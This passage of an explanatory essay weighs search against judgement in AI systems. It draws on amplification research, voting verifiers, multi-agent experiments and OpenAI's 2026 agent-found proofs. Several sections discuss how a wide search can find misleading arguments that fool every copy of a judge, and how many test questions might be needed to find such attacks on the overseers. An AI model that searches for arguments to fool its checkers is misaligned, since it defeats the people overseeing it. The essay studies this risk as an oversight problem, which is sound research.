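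Copies of one judge, however, tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models this by giving each candidate its own probability q that a judge accepts it. Adding judges makes acceptance less likely if q is below one half and more likely if q is above it. Suppose one wrong candidate in 1,000 fools a judge 90% of the time, and the rest do so 1% of the time. One judge accepts about 1.1% of wrong candidates. Eleven judges accept about 0.1%, and further judges don't help, because nearly all the remaining wrong candidates fool most judges. About 1.1 billion wrong candidates would be accepted in a 40-digit search.

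Christiano made the same distinction for people. A copy that misbehaves by chance on one day in a million is easy to outvote. But he wrote that if ten copies read the same misleading argument, all ten will misbehave. A wide search is good at finding such arguments.

The olympiad mathematics system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) shows the value and limits of voting. It writes proofs and stops searching when language models approve one. Two versions of the same model each judge a proof eight times, and the system accepts it only if all 16 judgements are favourable. A wrongly rejected proof can still be improved, but a wrongly accepted one ends the search. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements raised the false-acceptance rate from about 1% to 17%.

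In the same tests, one version's eight judgements let through eight incorrect proofs, or 4.5%. The other version rejected six of the eight. It would probably have rejected all of them if it had been equally strict and its mistakes had been unrelated. A third version rejected only two. Even the 1% rate limits the width of the search, since a search that tries 100 wrong proofs would accept at least one 63% of the time if the acceptances were independent.

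### Rejecting what nobody understands

A tree could also reject any candidate whose reasons its nodes can't follow. This would remove answers that score well for no visible reason, but it would also remove good ones. For example, it would have rejected many of Ramanujan's formulas until someone proved them. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People who always refuse such proposals permanently give up many things the AI could do for them, while competitors who accept them don't.

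The rule doesn't apply to answers with an exact checker, since nobody has to understand a machine-checked proof to know that it is valid. For other answers, judging whether an argument makes sense is a fallible check, so a wide search will favour arguments that seem clear, including wrong ones.

### Searching less

The most reliable remedy is to try fewer candidates. With a checker that accepts one wrong candidate in a million, a blind search can cover about 20 digits before we should expect a false answer. The tree will then miss longer answers unless its heuristics narrow the search enough to find them.

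Limiting what each node reads makes attacks rarer, but it also stops nodes from using knowledge that requires longer inputs. Designers could also test for attacks directly. Christiano estimated that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds, could produce about two million questions a year. He suspected that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so he thought it feasible to test 100 million random questions, the number he had guessed would be safe. A search through every string of 27 binary digits exceeds that number, with 134 million candidates.

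## What current AI systems show about dividing a search

To keep a tree's search narrow, its nodes need information about where to look. Since 2025, researchers have run systems in which several copies of a language model, or about 10,000 in one case, work on the same problem. These systems give some evidence about where that information comes from. But some of their tasks needed no search, and such tasks are much easier to divide.

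### A million steps with a known method

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER gave each move to a fresh copy of a language model. The copy received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It returned a move and the new position, which MAKER passed to the next copy.

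MAKER had several copies of a model vote on every move. In one version, the first answer to collect three votes won. Working alone, a model that makes a mistake once in a thousand moves would finish the puzzle without an error about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts. If the copies' mistakes are independent, a wrong move collects three votes first at most about once in 100 million moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. MAKER finished without an error, and most of its model calls were the first three votes on each move.

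A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests the copies tended to make the same mistakes on them. To reduce such mistakes, MAKER threw out replies with warning signs, such as excessive length or the wrong format, before counting votes.

The rule specified every move for the copies. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The effective branching factor is therefore 1, and a task with a million levels needs only a few million calls. Voting makes a fairly reliable judgement more reliable, so it would not help in a 60-digit search where the copies have no idea which digit is right.

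The position of 20 disks also fits into a short message that contains everything the next copy needs. The volunteers in Ought's relay had a harder task, because their notes had to convey how far someone had got in understanding a puzzle.

### One agent against several

When the method is not known in advance, the result depends on how the parts of the task fit together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, prompts and total computing. (An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code.) In one type of team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results at the end. In the other three, a lead agent directed the work, the agents talked directly to one another, or both. The study covered 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task.

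Teams with a lead agent scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. On web browsing, the best type of team scored about 9% higher. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an object in Minecraft uses up materials that later steps may need, so no agent can plan its part without knowing what the others are doing. Teams also used part of their fixed budget on messages, which left less for thinking about the task.

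The branches of a digit search are more like the financial tasks. A node searching for solutions that start with 0 needs nothing from the node searching for those that start with 1, so the work is easy to divide. Agents depend on one another only when they try to save work by sharing what they learn, as parallel SAT solvers do.

Sharing information takes more tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) as a team of agents grows. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams each agent used more, so the total grew faster than the number of agents. These figures measure only token use, and a larger team may still be worth the extra tokens if it builds something that a smaller one can't.

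### Repeating, splitting and sampling

*Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single attempt at each question with three simple ways of using more computation. The tests covered 14 of the 15 possible combinations of three recent models and five sets of difficult questions.

In the first method, the model sees its previous answer and tries again until two answers in a row agree or it has made three attempts. In the second, which is the closest to HCH, the model writes a list of subquestions, answers them in order with the earlier answers in view, and combines the results. Zhang and colleagues call this method "prune", though it doesn't cut branches from a search. In the third, the model answers the question five times independently, and the most common answer is used.

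| Method | Average gain in accuracy | Combinations improved | Calls per question | Gain per extra call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 2.18 points | 11 of 14 | 2.23 | 1.77 points |
| Splitting | 0.94 points | 10 of 14 | 4.04 | 0.31 points |
| Sampling | 5.98 points | 14 of 14 | 4.85 | 1.55 points |

Splitting did poorly even on reading questions that take several steps to answer, which should suit it. It changed accuracy on them by between −2.17 and +0.88 points across the three models, whereas an earlier trial with only 50 questions showed a gain of 5.3 points. Small experiments on decomposition can easily mislead, and Ought's experiments were even smaller in some respects.

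Much of the gain from sampling came from getting an answer at all, rather than from exploring different lines of reasoning. The models think before they answer, up to a limit of 16,000 tokens. On one set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used all its tokens and returned nothing in 51.2% of attempts. With five attempts per question, it returned nothing on 32.2% of the questions. If every attempt had failed independently with the same probability, that figure would have been only 3.5%. The model evidently ran out of tokens repeatedly on the same questions, which limited how much extra attempts could help.

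The experiment tested only one level of subquestions, with no training in how to divide a problem. Training models to decide when to delegate, as Yang and colleagues did for logic puzzles, may give better results. Zhang and colleagues also had no checker and did not judge partial answers, so their sampling method is not a tree search. They report no significance tests, and with 200 questions a single accuracy figure could be off by about seven points. Still, sampling did better than splitting in all 14 combinations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

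The computation needed for sampling grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Brown and colleagues (2024) in which the share of problems with at least one right answer rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each extra percentage point therefore required multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Proofs are a better test of search than these question sets, because a computer can check a finished proof exactly and a wrong one is worth little. AI laboratories have disclosed only part of how their models found proofs in 2026. The fullest account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

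The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up while a smooth force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI started the work on 1 September 2026 with an unreleased model and divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Different groups got different versions of the problem. Solving either of two versions would show that the motion always stays smooth, and solving either of the other two would show that it can break down. OpenAI laid out only these branches in advance. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code.

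Other groups worked on other problems at the same time. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems, so it moved agents there from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution to read. Later it had Codex, its coding agent, gather the most useful insights from each group, and used these to guide the other groups.

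A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

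Unlike nodes in plain HCH, which hear only from their parent and children, the agents could pass a discovery to the rest of their group. They still worked alone most of the time, writing about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. People also dealt with what Wentworth called credit assignment, by using success on a neighbouring problem to decide which branch deserved more work. OpenAI's account doesn't include a run with a single agent or with agents that could not communicate, so it doesn't show how much the size of the group contributed.

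The project began after OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which suggested that current methods could solve them. Willison wondered whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of searching.

### One prompt for each problem

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI published far more results with far less effort on each. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. Almost all came from one agent given one prompt, according to OpenAI's statements in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

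The model produced a result worth publishing for about one problem in 11. According to OpenAI's breakdown, given in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, or about one for every 17 problems, and another 27% settle special cases. By the paper's count, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof four days after the release. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

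According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive way of running its public models. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, so an average result can't have come from another team of 10,000 agents. The main exception was a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI said did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues took that to mean it needed much more computing.

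A model given one prompt can try and abandon many approaches in three hours. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, so nobody outside the company can count the abandoned approaches. The release did include the number of problems tried, which OpenAI had left out in August when it announced solutions to ten problems at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out then, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without finding a solution.

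A single counterexample can settle some open problems. Looking for one is similar to the searches described so far, since the answer may be short and easy to check. Only 21% of the October results were of this kind. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement by argument. One of them concerns Subset Sum, the running example. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release's results in computer science and related fields, lists an algorithm for it that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, slightly fewer than the 2^(n/2) of the method that splits the numbers into two halves. With 64 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces 4.3 billion steps to about 2.8 billion.

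### How much the models did not have to search

The token counts give a rough estimate of how much judgement the models used on these problems. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 2³⁷. Even if every token had been a complete candidate solution, a blind search of that size would cover only strings of 37 binary digits, which is about 14 words of ordinary English by the conversion Saunders used for Christiano's input limits.

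A proof of 20,000 words contains about 52,000 binary digits by the same conversion. If a model finds such a proof after trying at most 2³⁷ candidates, its effective branching factor is at most about 1.0005 per digit. By comparison, a heuristic that is right about 95% of the time in a digit search has a factor of about 1.2. The estimate is crude, because many different texts prove the same theorem and the model only has to find one. But hardly any texts of that length prove anything, so nearly all the narrowing still comes from the model's predictions of what to write next.

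The 10,000 agents wrote between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. With blind trial and error, that many more tokens would let them search only 13 to 17 more binary digits. A large team can make up for a few uncertain choices, or explore several promising approaches at once, but it cannot replace judgement that its members lack. Agents can do better than blind trial and error if they learn from one another's failures, which may be why OpenAI had them share what they found.

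Improving the model affects every choice in the search. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes project partly because its new model had suddenly become much better, and it switched the agents to a version with more training during the run. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, average scores also rose with the model's general ability, for single agents and for every type of team.

### When no short route exists

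In November, OpenAI's model settled two of the main open problems in optimisation, and one of the results shows a limit on what any judgement can do. Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. For example, it can find the cheapest mixture of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. The constraints define a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions, and when a best solution exists, there is normally one at a corner. The simplex method, the classic way to find it, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones.

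The number of edges needed to walk from one corner of a shape to another depends on the shape. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a shape with n sides in d dimensions. For a cube, n − d is 6 − 3 = 3, and three edges are enough. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more. Researchers then asked whether the number of edges needed is always at most some polynomial in n and d.

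OpenAI's model proved that for some shapes, even a simplex method that always picked the best edge would need more than a polynomial number of steps from some corners. Its heuristic would be perfect, so it would follow only one branch at each corner, but the path itself would be too long. The second result, released with the first, is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits the numbers have. It avoids the long paths by solving the problem differently, much as caching avoids a search through 2^10,000 routes on a map.

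Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls the 16 "polymath" projects that he and other mathematicians ran between 2009 and 2021, in which anyone could contribute ideas to a shared online discussion. One project worked on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture but did not settle it. This is a much looser comparison than the experiments with agents, because the volunteers came and went and had far less time in total than a large AI system. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing its model used, what prompt it got, or how much people guided it, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

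### Knowledge that every copy carries

The judgement in these systems is mostly in the trained weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and every copy of the model has all of them. When OpenAI divides a problem among 10,000 agents, each agent can still apply all of the model's mathematical knowledge to its part. A person in a tree also has all their background knowledge, but Dai objected that a question of a few words gives them little chance to use it. OpenAI did not say how much each agent could read, but the agents had papers from the internet, the Euler solution and summaries from other groups, so they probably read far more than Christiano's tightest limits allow.

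People contributed very little of the judgement through their prompts. Willison quotes a prompt Anthropic used when its model found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, in which the researchers wrote "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Encouragement like this may lead a model to persist, but it doesn't show the model which branch is promising.

The weights may also contain the results of other people's searches. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related equations with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It said that data derived from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

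A network's judgement can be good enough to make an enormous search nearly unnecessary. This is encouraging for iterated amplification, and Saunders's scheme for searching in stages depends on it. The agents also passed on some insights in writing, as one group's solution helped another make progress on a harder problem. This supports Christiano's view, though the agents that read the solution had the same weights as those that wrote it, and a person might have learned much less from it.

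The results do not support the idea that people could supply this judgement through a tree of small questions. OpenAI did not describe how it trained the model, and nothing in its account suggests that the judgement came from a tree of human decisions. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, splitting questions into subquestions was the least useful method, and the models wrote the subquestions themselves.

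Lean divides a proof into steps that a person could check one at a time. But Lean checks only that each step follows from the ones before it, and doesn't record why the model chose that route over the thousands it could have taken. The agents' messages might contain some of those reasons. At one minute each, reading the 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes would take one person about 22 years of full-time work. Even then, some reasons could be missing, because the agents had no need to write down information that every copy already had.
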